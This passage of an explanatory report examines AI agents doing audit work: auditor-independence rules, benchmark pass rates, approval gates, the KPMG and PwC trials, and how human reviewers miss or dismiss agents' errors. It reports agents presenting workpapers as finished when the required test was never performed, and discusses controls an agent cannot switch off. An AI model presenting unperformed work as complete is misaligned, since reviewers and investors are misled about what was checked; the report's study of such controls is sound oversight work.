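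A genuine log entry can also mislead if the work it records was incomplete, such as when the agent reads only the first part of a long bank file. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and found that 74 readings had stopped exactly at its tool's size limit. They want every record that supports an opinion to show whether the reading finished, which population it came from and what it excluded.

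### Independence in the legal sense

An external auditor can use entirely separate systems and still lack legal independence. Under the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's ability to judge impartially. The SEC first considers whether a relationship or service:

- creates a mutual or conflicting interest;
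- puts auditors in the position of auditing their own work;
- makes them act as the client's management or employees;
- makes them advocates for the client.

#### When the auditor's agent fixes something

Suppose the auditor's agent finds a January sale in the manufacturer's December revenue and corrects the entry in the ledger. The auditor has then helped prepare the records it is auditing, which the rule prohibits unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit. If the agent also chose the accounting treatment, it probably made a decision that belongs to management. The auditor can avoid both problems by having the agent draft the correction without posting it. The audit team then reviews the draft, and the client decides whether to post it.

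It is harder to tell whether an auditor is still independent when its agent runs all year. The SEC rule also prohibits an auditor from performing any "ongoing monitoring function" for an audit client. An agent that reads the ledger daily to gather audit evidence may be acceptable. But if it sends alerts to the finance department and staff begin to rely on them to catch errors, the auditor has arguably become part of the controls it must assess. Running management's SOX tests would raise a similar problem, because the rule restricts outsourced internal audit work on accounting controls.

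UK auditors also face independence risks when they share what their tools find. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the FRC's November 2026 guidance describes management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity threats. For example, an auditor who shows a client results from a proprietary tool may appear to be advertising for future work. Telling the board about a control deficiency is different, because auditing standards require it. Umesh reports that the guidance also covers giving the client access to the tool.

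#### Using a client's model

An audit firm may want to use a model from an AI developer that it audits. The SEC prohibits audit firms from having direct or material indirect business relationships with their audit clients, except when the firm is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". A subscription on standard terms probably qualifies for this exception, but developing an audit product together and sharing the revenue probably doesn't. A large custom contract is harder to classify, particularly if the firm could not complete its other audits without the client's model.

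The SEC may clarify such cases. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has suggested that the rules may need to address "AI-enabled business relationships and technological entanglements", according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the SEC was preparing new guidance on auditors' conflicts of interest.

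Even if the subscription is legal, the firm has good reason not to use the developer's model to audit the developer. A developer that hosts the model could see the auditor's prompts, including which transactions the auditor suspects, and it also controls a system used to check its own accounts. Using another vendor's model for that engagement would avoid both problems without changing the firm's other audits.

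### Whether separation costs too much

A firm that duplicates every agent has to pay for, certify and secure two sets of systems. Using a second vendor also gives another company access to client data. Smaller firms may have no choice of model because their audit software comes with one built in.

But full duplication is rarely necessary. A firm can separate just the checks that a conclusion depends on, and many of those need no second language model. A short program can compare invoices with orders, for example. If a check requires reading and judgement, the firm can use another vendor's model or have a person repeat a sample. A small firm with a single built-in model can still use a person.

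Separate systems may also detect more faults than a separate organisation does. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family detects 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with separate models, a fixed-rule program and protected records detects 51.6%, or 30.6% if its models are less independent than the calculation first assumes. These percentages are only illustrative. An internal team still cannot replace the independent external auditor that the law requires.

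Tamper-evident logging should need little extra computing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, sets a target of less than a millisecond per event. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Setting up the outside copy and checking it regularly will probably cost more than the computing.

False alarms may be the largest ongoing expense, since a person has to resolve each one, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations omit them. Before paying for a second agent, a firm can test both agents on the same 100 planted faults and a set of clean items. If the first agent misses 20 faults and the second catches 16 of them, the second check adds a great deal. If the second catches only two and raises dozens of false alarms on the clean items, the firm would do better to spend the money on a fixed-rule program or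 a human tester.

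## How reliably agents complete audit workpapers

Whether a firm needs a second agent, a fixed-rule program or a human tester depends on how often the first agent makes mistakes and in which procedures. The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested agents on whole workpapers. Other researchers have tested agents on bookkeeping, company filings and past frauds.

### Eight attempts at each workpaper

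The six invented companies are manufacturers and staffing firms. To make their records realistic, Huang and colleagues took statistics from past audits, added random noise to protect the clients, and generated ledgers, invoices and bank documents designed to agree with one another. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours helping to build and check the material.

Each company has seven or eight workpapers, 45 in all. The agent also receives the audit plan and the assessed risks, so people have already decided what to test. Each of eleven models attempted every workpaper eight times. Grading software ran about ten checks on each result, comparing it with an auditor's reference answers. It used a language model where the right answer could take several forms. A workpaper passes only if it meets every check that applies, but it may still contain errors because the checks cover only a sample of its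 contents.

The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Attempts passed | Checks met | Workpapers passed on all eight attempts | Workpapers passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.17% | 95.84% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.83% | 94.81% | 31% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.22% | 91.12% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.61% | 90.95% | 13% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.89% | 86.01% | 0% | 58% |
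| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.50% | 87.88% | 18% | 44% |

Opus 5.5 met almost 96% of the checks but passed only 69% of its attempts. These figures are consistent, since a model that gets each of ten checks right 96% of the time will get all ten right about two times in three. A failed workpaper from Opus 5.5 typically has one or two wrong answers among ten. At a 69% pass rate, two or three workpapers in a set of eight would contain an error that the grading detects.

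### Why the failures cluster

Some workpapers are much harder for the agent than others. Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers, failed all eight on six, and had mixed results on the other 19, where it passed about 59% of the time. If every workpaper had the same 69.17% chance of passing on each attempt, the agent would pass all eight on only about two of them (0.6917⁸, or about 5%). A firm can therefore concentrate its checks on the harder workpapers.

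Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would catch some errors. When Opus 5.5 attempted the same workpaper twice, both attempts passed about 60% of the time, both failed 21% of the time, and only one passed 19% of the time. A comparison would therefore reveal a little under half of the pairs that contain an error, plus any in which both attempts failed with different mistakes. The comparison is least useful on the six workpapers that the agent never got right, because both attempts may give the same wrong answer.

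The 20 workpapers that passed all eight test runs still need some checking, because the true failure rate on any one of them could be as high as 31% (at a 95% confidence level). Before relaxing its checks on a procedure, a firm needs many more than eight test runs, preferably on records from several companies.

The difficulty depends heavily on the type of workpaper.

| Workpaper | Attempts passed, all models | Checks met by Opus 5.5 | Median agent time | Estimated time by hand |
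|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 95% | 100% | 7 min | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68% | 100% | 9 min | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56% | 99% | 8 min | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54% | 96% | 8 min | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52% | 99.9% | 8 min | 3–5 hours |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 17% | 97% | 12 min | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 8% | 88% | 10 min | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4% | 89% | 12 min | 6–10 hours |

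An agent that reliably establishes whether the client supplied every journal entry may still be a poor choice for the manufacturer's receivables. This difference supports the FRC's view that firms should certify a tool for a particular use, since a single approval for "audit fieldwork" would cover both tasks. It also affects how much time agents can save, because the three workpapers that take people longest are the three that agents fail most often.

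### Four recurring mistakes

Auditors compared some of the agents' workpapers with reference versions and found four recurring kinds of mistake, each of which needs a different control. Huang and colleagues give no count for any kind, and one workpaper can contain several, so it isn't clear which is most common.

Agents sometimes changed one part of a workpaper without accounting for the effects on the rest. For example, one agent added amounts to a table column whose total should have excluded them. Software can catch many of these errors by recalculating the totals after every edit and comparing them with the ledger. This control takes little effort because no one has to judge the evidence.

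Agents also stopped searching too early. One looked for shipping details in a schedule prepared for year-end testing, didn't find them, and concluded they were unavailable, although the full shipping log contained them. Before reporting that evidence is missing, an agent should have to list the files it opened, and software should compare that list with an index of the engagement's files. In this case, the comparison would have shown the tester that the agent hadn't opened the shipping log.

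In other cases the agent found a document but didn't consider who had made it. For example, it matched receivables to the client's own cash report when a bank statement was available. Part of the control can be automated. The sample file set that Huang and colleagues describe keeps the client's documents in one folder and documents sent directly to the auditor in another, so software could label every file by its origin. The label has to record both who wrote a document and how it arrived. If the procedure calls for outside evidence and the agent cites a client file, the software would hold the workpaper until a person approves the substitution.

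The fourth mistake was completing items that should have been left open. Auditors look at events after the year-end because these can affect the accounts. In one such procedure, the client had not supplied the later records, and the agent documented work on transactions from the year under audit instead. It should have recorded that it couldn't perform the procedure. This mistake is probably the most dangerous of the four because the workpaper looks finished even though nobody has done the test.

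To keep an agent from completing a workpaper without the necessary evidence, software can check beforehand that the required files exist and cover the right dates. The template should also accept "could not perform" as a result. A firm can test the agent by removing a necessary file from some cases and counting any completed workpaper in those cases as a failure. The published pass rates may understate this problem because the graders excluded the parts of each workpaper affected by missing or faulty information.

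### Agents that correct other agents' workpapers

Huang and colleagues also had ten models review and correct the same 45 completed workpapers, with one attempt at each. A randomly chosen model had prepared each workpaper. Before review, 28.89% of the workpapers passed. Opus 5.5's corrections raised that share to 62.22%, the largest improvement, while GPT-6 Astra's raised it only to 33.33%.

Every model improved the average, but some individual workpapers got worse. A reviewing agent should therefore propose its changes in a separate version, so that a person can see what it altered. Someone also has to check the workpapers it leaves unchanged, because 17 of the 45 still failed after the best review.

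Opus 5.5 passed 62% of the time when correcting workpapers and 69% when preparing them from scratch. With one review per workpaper, that difference could easily be chance. Still, a firm that prepares workpapers with a cheap model and corrects them with an expensive one should test whether using the expensive one from the start works better. Huang and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same workpapers.

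### Minutes compared with hours

The agents' median times ranged from seven to twelve minutes, while auditors estimated two to twelve hours for the same work by hand. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $3.30 on average. These figures exclude a senior auditor's review and any corrections, so a firm can't treat the difference in times as time saved.

Review may also take longer than usual. Auditors found that the agents described at length how they reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed. The agents often wrote in sentence fragments and formatted the cells badly. A template with separate, short fields for the evidence, result and conclusion might help.

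How an agent accesses the files also affects its speed. On one company's eight workpapers, GPT-6 Astra took 283 minutes using a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, and an average of 65 minutes using typed commands. Half of its workpapers passed with the desktop and about 55% with commands. Many audit applications offer no direct connection for an agent, so the faster time may not apply to them.

### The human comparison

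Huang and colleagues don't estimate how often auditors would have passed the same checks, because too few auditors completed the workpapers. The nearest comparison with human work comes from bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that accountants do when they close the books each month, such as reconciling accounts and recording unpaid expenses. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly on all eight attempts, and every model failed 58% of the tasks on every attempt.

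These scores, which look much worse than the audit results, are poor estimates of how often an agent would fail at ordinary accounting work. The researchers had filtered the task pool to keep tasks on which three leading models scored poorly, and none of the tasks covered auditing. The analysis of the errors is more useful to an auditor.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found that most were reasoning errors and none involved tool use. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong basis or authority. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. The report was relevant, but the director had no standing to give that permission, a problem an auditor would recognise from the receivables test.

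People also make many errors on such tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor, the company behind these bookkeeping tests, gave simplified versions of four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. The accountants scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

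The comparison put the accountants at a disadvantage. The tasks had evolved to defeat language models, so they contained traps that built on one another, and a single overlooked number could ruin the score. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30%. Barton accepts that the study measured close reading and instruction-following, which models do best, and left out client communication. Even so, a firm has no grounds to assume that its staff would make fewer errors than an agent on a well-defined procedure. It should test both on the same cases before deciding which needs more checking.

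### Calculations in company filings

Agents had more trouble with published filings. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 67 audit cases built from 50 SEC filings. In each case, the agent had to find a reported figure and recalculate it from other figures in the filing, using the relationships defined by the filing's data tags. For example, it might find total assets and add up the components. An answer counted as correct only if both values were right.

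The best combination of model and software answered 54.73% of cases correctly. It never extracted the wrong reported figure, but its recalculated value was wrong in 39.80% of cases. The remaining answers had an invalid format. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but the agent still has to select the right components and signs. Where the filing already defines the calculation, a fixed program may be better than an agent.

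Peng and colleagues also ran the same models in five agent frameworks, the software that manages a model's steps and tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.92% in one framework and 46.77% in another. Much of the difference came from format, since 59% of its answers in the weaker framework were invalid. Benchek and colleagues compared two frameworks on their bookkeeping tasks and found an average difference of only 1.2 percentage points, although one model scored 7.5 points higher in one framework than in the other. A firm can't know in advance how much the framework will affect its results, so it should certify the model and the framework together.

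### Detecting fraud

Agents may be much weaker at noticing that someone is trying to mislead them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, took 84 SEC enforcement cases and tested eight models on three tasks:

- In 34 cases, the model received original and corrected figures along with management's explanation of the company's performance, and had to decide whether the explanation was misleading. Every model recognised at least 33 as misleading.
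- In 294 cases, it received only a passage from the company's report. The best model, a version of Qwen, recognised 24.5% of the passages as misleading. GPT-5.5 recognised 4.1%.
- In 295 cases, it received a description of the misconduct and had to choose among five types, such as recording revenue too early. The best score was 52.2%.

Every explanation and passage in the first two tasks was misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100% on both. The tasks therefore cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about an honest company. The models scored low on the second task partly because of its design. A misleading passage can be plausible on its own, and the models had no ledger or corrected figures to compare it with, while an auditor would have the underlying records.

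The results are still a firm reason not to ask an agent whether management's explanation "sounds reasonable". If the manufacturer attributes higher sales to strong demand, the agent should have to compare that explanation with shipping dates, returns and payments, and a person should judge what any discrepancy means. Improper timing of revenue was the most common type of misconduct Liu and colleagues recorded, accounting for 110 of the 295 cases. Revenue workpapers were also among those that agents failed most often in Huang and colleagues' test.

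### Control testing

SOX teams have less evidence to rely on, because these researchers tested work on transactions, balances and disclosures. The closest published test is TrustBench, one developer's project, in which models look for planted faults in invented policies, settings and logs. It uses the controls in SOC 2 reports, several of which, such as access and change management, resemble IT general controls. Models lose points for reporting apparent faults that have a valid explanation.

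The best average score was 70%, on a measure that combines missed faults with false alarms. Models did worst on some of the cases that required a judgement about materiality. The grading relies on keywords, so it can penalise a useful observation that the developer did not anticipate. TrustBench is therefore weak evidence of how accurate an agent would be on the manufacturer's access review. A SOX team can get better evidence by running its agent on last year's tests, if people have rechecked the old conclusions.

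### From invented companies to real audits

The records of the six companies in Huang and colleagues' test contain few of the gaps and contradictions that auditors meet in practice. The tasks are also staff-level work with the planning already done, so the results don't indicate whether an agent could assess a company's risks. The agents couldn't ask the client for a missing file, which made the test harder than a real audit in that respect.

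The sample is also small. If the 45 workpapers were a random sample, the 44% that Opus 5.5 passed on all eight attempts would be compatible with a true share between 30% and 59%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the workpapers come from only six companies.

The two lead authors did the research while employed at Modus, an audit software company that also supported it. Modus has a commercial interest in showing that agents are useful. But the paper reports frequent failures and advises against using agents without professional oversight. The tasks and grading code are also public, so others can repeat the test.

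Newer models may do better, but Huang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Both appear in Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests models on the kind of research financial analysts do. On 19 November 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The small gap suggests that the newest models might not be far ahead of Opus 5.5 on audit work either, though an analyst's research differs from vouching invoices. In bookkeeping, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5%, up from 56.4% in the original paper. It covers 100 tasks instead of 160, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

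The same model can also produce very different results depending on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing it does before it answers. Most models in the audit test ran at medium effort. When Huang and colleagues varied the setting for GPT-6 Astra, its pass rate rose from 24% at the lowest level to 44% at medium and 71% at the highest, slightly above Opus 5.5's result at medium. At the highest level, each workpaper cost $8.27 and took 25 minutes, which is still little compared with an auditor's time. A firm should therefore certify the agent at a specific effort level and prevent teams from lowering it to save money.

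## Whether human approval and review catch the agent's errors

The best agent in Huang and colleagues' test failed at least one check in 31% of its attempts, so a firm using it relies on people to find the mistakes. All four approaches to minimum controls depend on people, whether to review output, authorise an action or resolve what a checking agent finds. People can do these jobs only if the agent stops at the right moments and gives them enough information to decide.

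### Where the agent should stop

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a named person authorises the next step or accepts the output. There are four kinds:

- A gate before an action covers steps that are hard to undo. For example, the agent drafts a letter to the manufacturer's largest customer, and a person reads it before it goes out.
- A planned checkpoint comes at a fixed place in the work, whatever the agent has found so far.
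- An exception gate stops the agent when something is wrong, missing or uncertain.
- Final sign-off comes when the workpaper is complete and a person takes responsibility for it.

Serious errors often take the least work to catch and fix at an early checkpoint. Suppose the agent plans to match 60 invoices to the client's own cash report, which is the wrong file. A manager who reads the plan can correct it in a minute. At final sign-off, the manager has to notice that all 60 completed matches cite the wrong file, and someone then has to redo them.

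Exception gates are harder to design because something has to trigger them. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that an audit stays defensible if the system can identify which answers to hand back to a person. Agents aren't good at this yet. Those that Huang and colleagues tested tended not to leave items open, even when the necessary evidence was missing. Fixed rules should therefore stop the work when a required file is absent, when a client document replaces an outside one, or when a difference exceeds a set amount. The agent may stop in other cases, but it should not be able to switch these rules off.

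| Step | Gate | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the test | Planned checkpoint | The assertion or control, the proposed evidence and who produced it |
| Select invoices or quarters | Planned checkpoint | The full population, its agreement with the ledger, the method and the selection |
| Read files in the engagement folder | None, if access limits work | Nothing |
| Send a request or question | Before the action | The exact message, recipient and attachments |
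| Match invoices or compare user lists | Exception gate | Both documents, the difference and where the agent searched |
| Replace missing evidence | Exception gate | The evidence required, the proposed substitute and its origin |
| Decide what an exception means | Exception gate, with a person deciding | The client's explanation, the evidence for it and the possible misstatement |
| Accept the workpaper | Final sign-off | The conclusion, the evidence, any open items and the results of rechecking |

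The reviewer needs the source documents beside the agent's result, because with only an explanation, the reviewer can judge only whether the explanation makes sense. As with signed workpapers, the approval must apply to one exact version, so a letter that the agent edits after approval needs a new approval.

Requiring too many human approvals can make review worse. Suppose the agent compares all 4,000 of the manufacturer's invoices with bank deposits and flags 3% of them. At ten minutes each, the 120 exceptions would take a person 20 hours to review. A team that had planned to examine 60 invoices may be tempted to clear the exceptions in bulk. It could instead sort them by cause and examine a few from each group, but it might then miss a fraud that looks like a routine exception.

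### KPMG's Project Exponential

In a 2026 trial, KPMG deployed more than 100 agents across all phases of an audit of an unnamed medium-sized company in London's FTSE 250 index. It ran its ordinary audit of the same company alongside the trial. KPMG did not use the trial to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which summarises a Financial Times report from November.

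*KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months and operated it. They gave the agents objectives and information about the company and its previous audits. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) adds that people checked the work throughout and signed off the results of the trial.

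An auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. How reassuring this is depends on how the auditor learned of the failure. If the agent stopped and asked for help, an exception gate worked. If the auditor noticed the problem while reading finished work, review caught an error the agent had not flagged.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, told reporters that the AI audit agreed with the normal one "in most cases" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). Burnet said that the agents went deeper in some areas and asked better questions, and that the trial had strengthened the view that people remain essential.

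These statements are good evidence that KPMG could run agents through a whole audit with people supervising them, but much weaker evidence of accuracy. "Most cases" could mean 60% or 95%, and a single disagreement about revenue might matter more than 50 agreements about office equipment. Two audits can also agree because both missed the same error, which is more likely here because the agents received information from KPMG's earlier audits. The trial also doesn't measure how well people catch agents' errors, which would require counting the errors they missed. Burnet has an interest in both parts of the message, since KPMG sells its technology and its auditors' judgement together.

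KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before considering wider use with clients. Burnet warned that few companies have data clean enough for agents on this scale, so the first client may have been easier than most. The next trials could produce much better evidence. A partner outside both teams could decide who was right whenever the agents and the ordinary team disagree. KPMG could then publish how many errors each side made, which gates caught the agents' errors, and how many hours people spent supervising.

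### PwC's guardrails

PwC, another of the four largest accounting firms, has also tested full AI audits alongside ordinary ones, according to Daily Pioneer. PwC has described its safeguards in more detail than its results. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports that PwC builds its own agents, controls the data that goes into them, and puts each tool through a governance process and many pilots before release. After release, an evaluation tool runs metrics daily and lets users look back at what the AI did. Professionals direct, supervise and review the work, according to PwC's *Experience beyond numbers*.

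Daily metrics can reveal a faulty update much sooner than quarterly checks, but whether they also reveal audit errors depends on what PwC measures. In CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025), a PwC representative says that for many tools the bigger measure of success is how helpful the tool was and whether it made the process faster. A tool could score well on both if reviewers approved its output without reading it.

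PwC Australia describes its model as "human in the loop", meaning that a person directs, authorises or reviews the agent's work while it runs. The phrase covers both a manager who approves every letter and one who glances at 50 finished workpapers. PwC's statements show which kinds of control a large firm considers necessary, but PwC gives no figure for how many errors those controls catch.

### When reviewers accept too much

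Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The most useful numbers on it come from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which tested a task much like checking an agent's extracted figures. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with one figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored the last seven answers, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

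People judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the supposed AI figure | Share caught | Similar error in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | $13,400 becomes $18,400 |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% | The agent takes a deposit from the wrong month |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% | The agent accepts the client's cash report as outside evidence |

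The kind of mistake in the third row is the most worrying for auditors, because agents make it and the numbers still match. People also rejected correct work. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't understand the accounting rules for emissions, and only 21% accepted it.

Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy hardly changed. In an audit firm, rejecting a result should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation, tired reviewers will probably approve more.

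A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either. People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors than sceptics, but Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

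The participants were not auditors, had only a short tutorial and faced no consequences for being wrong. Every group also saw a figure described as coming from an AI, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made without seeing such a figure. The experiment is better evidence of which errors reviewers miss than of how much the AI label contributed to those errors.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, labelled as coming from a person or an AI. An audit firm could test whether such labels affect how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them identical faulty workpapers, half labelled as a junior's work and half as an agent's. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers says that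 people debating AI in education tend to assume that human oversight works instead of testing it.

Other experiments have found related biases in auditors. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes an experiment that replicated earlier findings that audit staff assess risk less accurately when workpapers are already filled in with prior-year content. An agent's draft is also a pre-filled workpaper, and it may look more current than last year's. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports another experiment, in which auditors' impressions of a tool's sophistication appeared to bias their judgements. A firm that tells staff its agent is highly advanced may be making their review worse.

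### When auditors dismiss good advice

Auditors can also trust AI too little. In a 2022 experiment by Commerford and colleagues, auditors relied less on contradictory evidence when it came from an AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist. Holmstrom and Peters cite the experiment in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

Two further experiments suggest a reason. According to Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, AI-supported advice can make auditors feel that their own skills are inadequate, and they defend themselves by discounting good advice. The researchers tested whether a brief self-affirmation exercise, in which people reflect on their values or strengths, would help. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), they explain that they had expected highly experienced auditors to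 doubt the algorithms, but found that the reaction had more to do with professional identity.

An auditor who has used a poor AI tool has good reason to check the next one carefully. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports a survey in which 63% of auditors found their AI tools neither comprehensive nor user-friendly, and 65% thought they lacked depth. Distrust becomes a problem when the auditor dismisses a specific finding without looking at the evidence.

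Overtrust and distrust of an agent can both leave exceptions out of the audit file. An overtrusting reviewer accepts a workpaper that reports no problems, while a distrustful one dismisses a missing deposit as another of the tool's mistakes. A firm should therefore require reviewers to name their evidence for dismissing an exception as well as for accepting a clean result.

In an experiment in *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to speak up about an audit issue when they used a chatbot, especially if they worked remotely. This helps only after someone has noticed the issue.

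### Flawed reports from large firms

Large firms have published AI-assisted work that even a light review should have stopped. In October 2025, KPMG released a report on customer experience and agentic AI. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, later checked the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately pointed to real sources, according to *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). About half of the cited claims appeared to be false or misattributed. The report also stated that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while another KPMG publication from the same month put the figure at 71%.

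GPTZero benefits commercially from finding false citations, but anyone can check whether a cited article exists. A reviewer who had opened ten of the citations at random would almost certainly have found a false one. Either nobody reviewed the references or the reviewers read the text without opening the sources. The second possibility matters for audits because workpapers also cite documents that a hurried reviewer may never open.

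Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, treats recent failures of this kind at large firms as a warning about auditing, although they did not occur in audits. Unlike an audit, a marketing report doesn't go through an engagement team's formal review or a regulator's inspection, and nobody signs an opinion on it. The failures show that a large firm's reputation and staff don't guarantee a careful review, but they don't show how often audit reviewers miss an agent's errors.

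### How many errors remain after review

If 31% of workpapers contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, about 6% remain wrong:

0.31 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.062

In a set of 100 workpapers, reviewers would correct about 25 of the 31 faulty ones and miss the other six. They would find nothing wrong with 75 workpapers, including those six, so a workpaper with a clean review would still have about an 8% chance of being wrong.

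The 80% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Share of faulty workpapers caught | Workpapers still wrong | Chance that a workpaper with a clean review is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 18% |
| 30% | 22% | 24% |

The first row would be roughly right if most of the agent's errors were wrong digits and auditors spotted them about as well as Beck and colleagues' participants did. If most were errors about what counts as evidence, the last row might be closer. Trained auditors should do better than people given only a short tutorial, but only a test with planted errors would show how much better. The calculation also assumes that reviewers fix every error in a workpaper they reject and add none of their own.

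### Redoing a random sample

Audit reviewers normally use judgement to decide what to examine and, as Huang and colleagues note, don't systematically redo every procedure. That makes sense when a reviewer knows the junior who did the work and can ask about it. For an agent's work, the firm should also have a person repeat a random sample of tests from the source documents without first seeing the agent's answers.

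A reviewer can find no errors in a small sample even when the agent's error rate is substantial. If the reviewer redoes 25 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of 25 clean items is 0.89²⁵, or about 5%. With 60 clean items, the upper limit is about 5%, as it was for the retest cases. Dividing three by the number of clean items gives a quick approximation of the limit.

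If an agent tested all 4,000 of the manufacturer's invoices and a reviewer found no errors in 25 of them, the agent could still have about 450 wrong results. With 60 clean items, it could still have nearly 200. If one of the 60 is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises to almost 8%, and the team has to find out whether the same cause affected other invoices. These estimates hold only if the items are chosen at random. The reviewer should also examine suspicious items, but count them separately.

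Some evidence suggests that redoing the work finds errors that other checks miss. In tests of *PaperAnchor* (2026), which checks numbers in AI-written research papers, a person recalculated 122 numbers from the original files and found 13 errors. A program that recomputed the numbers had caught 11 of them, while an AI audit agent had caught two. The comparison probably favours the program, because the 122 numbers included every correct number it had flagged but only some of those it had passed.

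The same person also accepted six of 13 numbers that two AI auditors had agreed were wrong. In three cases, the person treated written comments in a results file as evidence, which the instructions had not clearly ruled out. An auditor who redoes the receivables test could make a similar mistake by opening the client's cash report. Re-performance instructions therefore have to specify the evidence, preferably by naming the file.

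How much of the agent's work to redo also depends on the consequences of missing an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates this for a short financial brief. Checking the whole brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, or 600 minutes, so a full check is worth the time if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. AI reviewers given these times mostly checked either everything or nothing, and switched near 4.5%. If human reviewers respond similarly, telling them that an agent is "99% accurate" could stop them from checking at all.

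If a receivables workpaper takes eight hours by hand and a missed error would take up 100 hours of the firm's time, the threshold for redoing the agent's work is an 8% error rate. The agents in Huang and colleagues' test failed receivables workpapers far more often than that. On these figures, a firm should redo the agent's work in full, which would remove most of the time saved. It may do better to have people perform the procedure and use the agent to find documents. Investors also bear much of the cost of a wrong audit, so a threshold based only on the firm's costs would be too high.

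### Whether juniors will still learn to review

Today's reviewers learned much of what they know by preparing workpapers. A senior who once spent a week chasing a missing bank statement has some idea why a client's own report is a poor substitute. Agents are taking over the work that juniors used to learn from, so the firm may not have the knowledgeable reviewers it will still need in ten years.

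Holmstrom and Peters expect that automation will also lower auditors' motivation, and then their judgement, by giving them less control over their work, fewer chances to become competent and less contact with colleagues. They propose two experiments. In the first, junior auditors would either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, and then answer questions that measure motivation and careful thinking. In the second, more senior auditors would do the same kind of task and then make a separate audit judgement. The proposal explains well how the damage might occur, but it has no results to show that it does.

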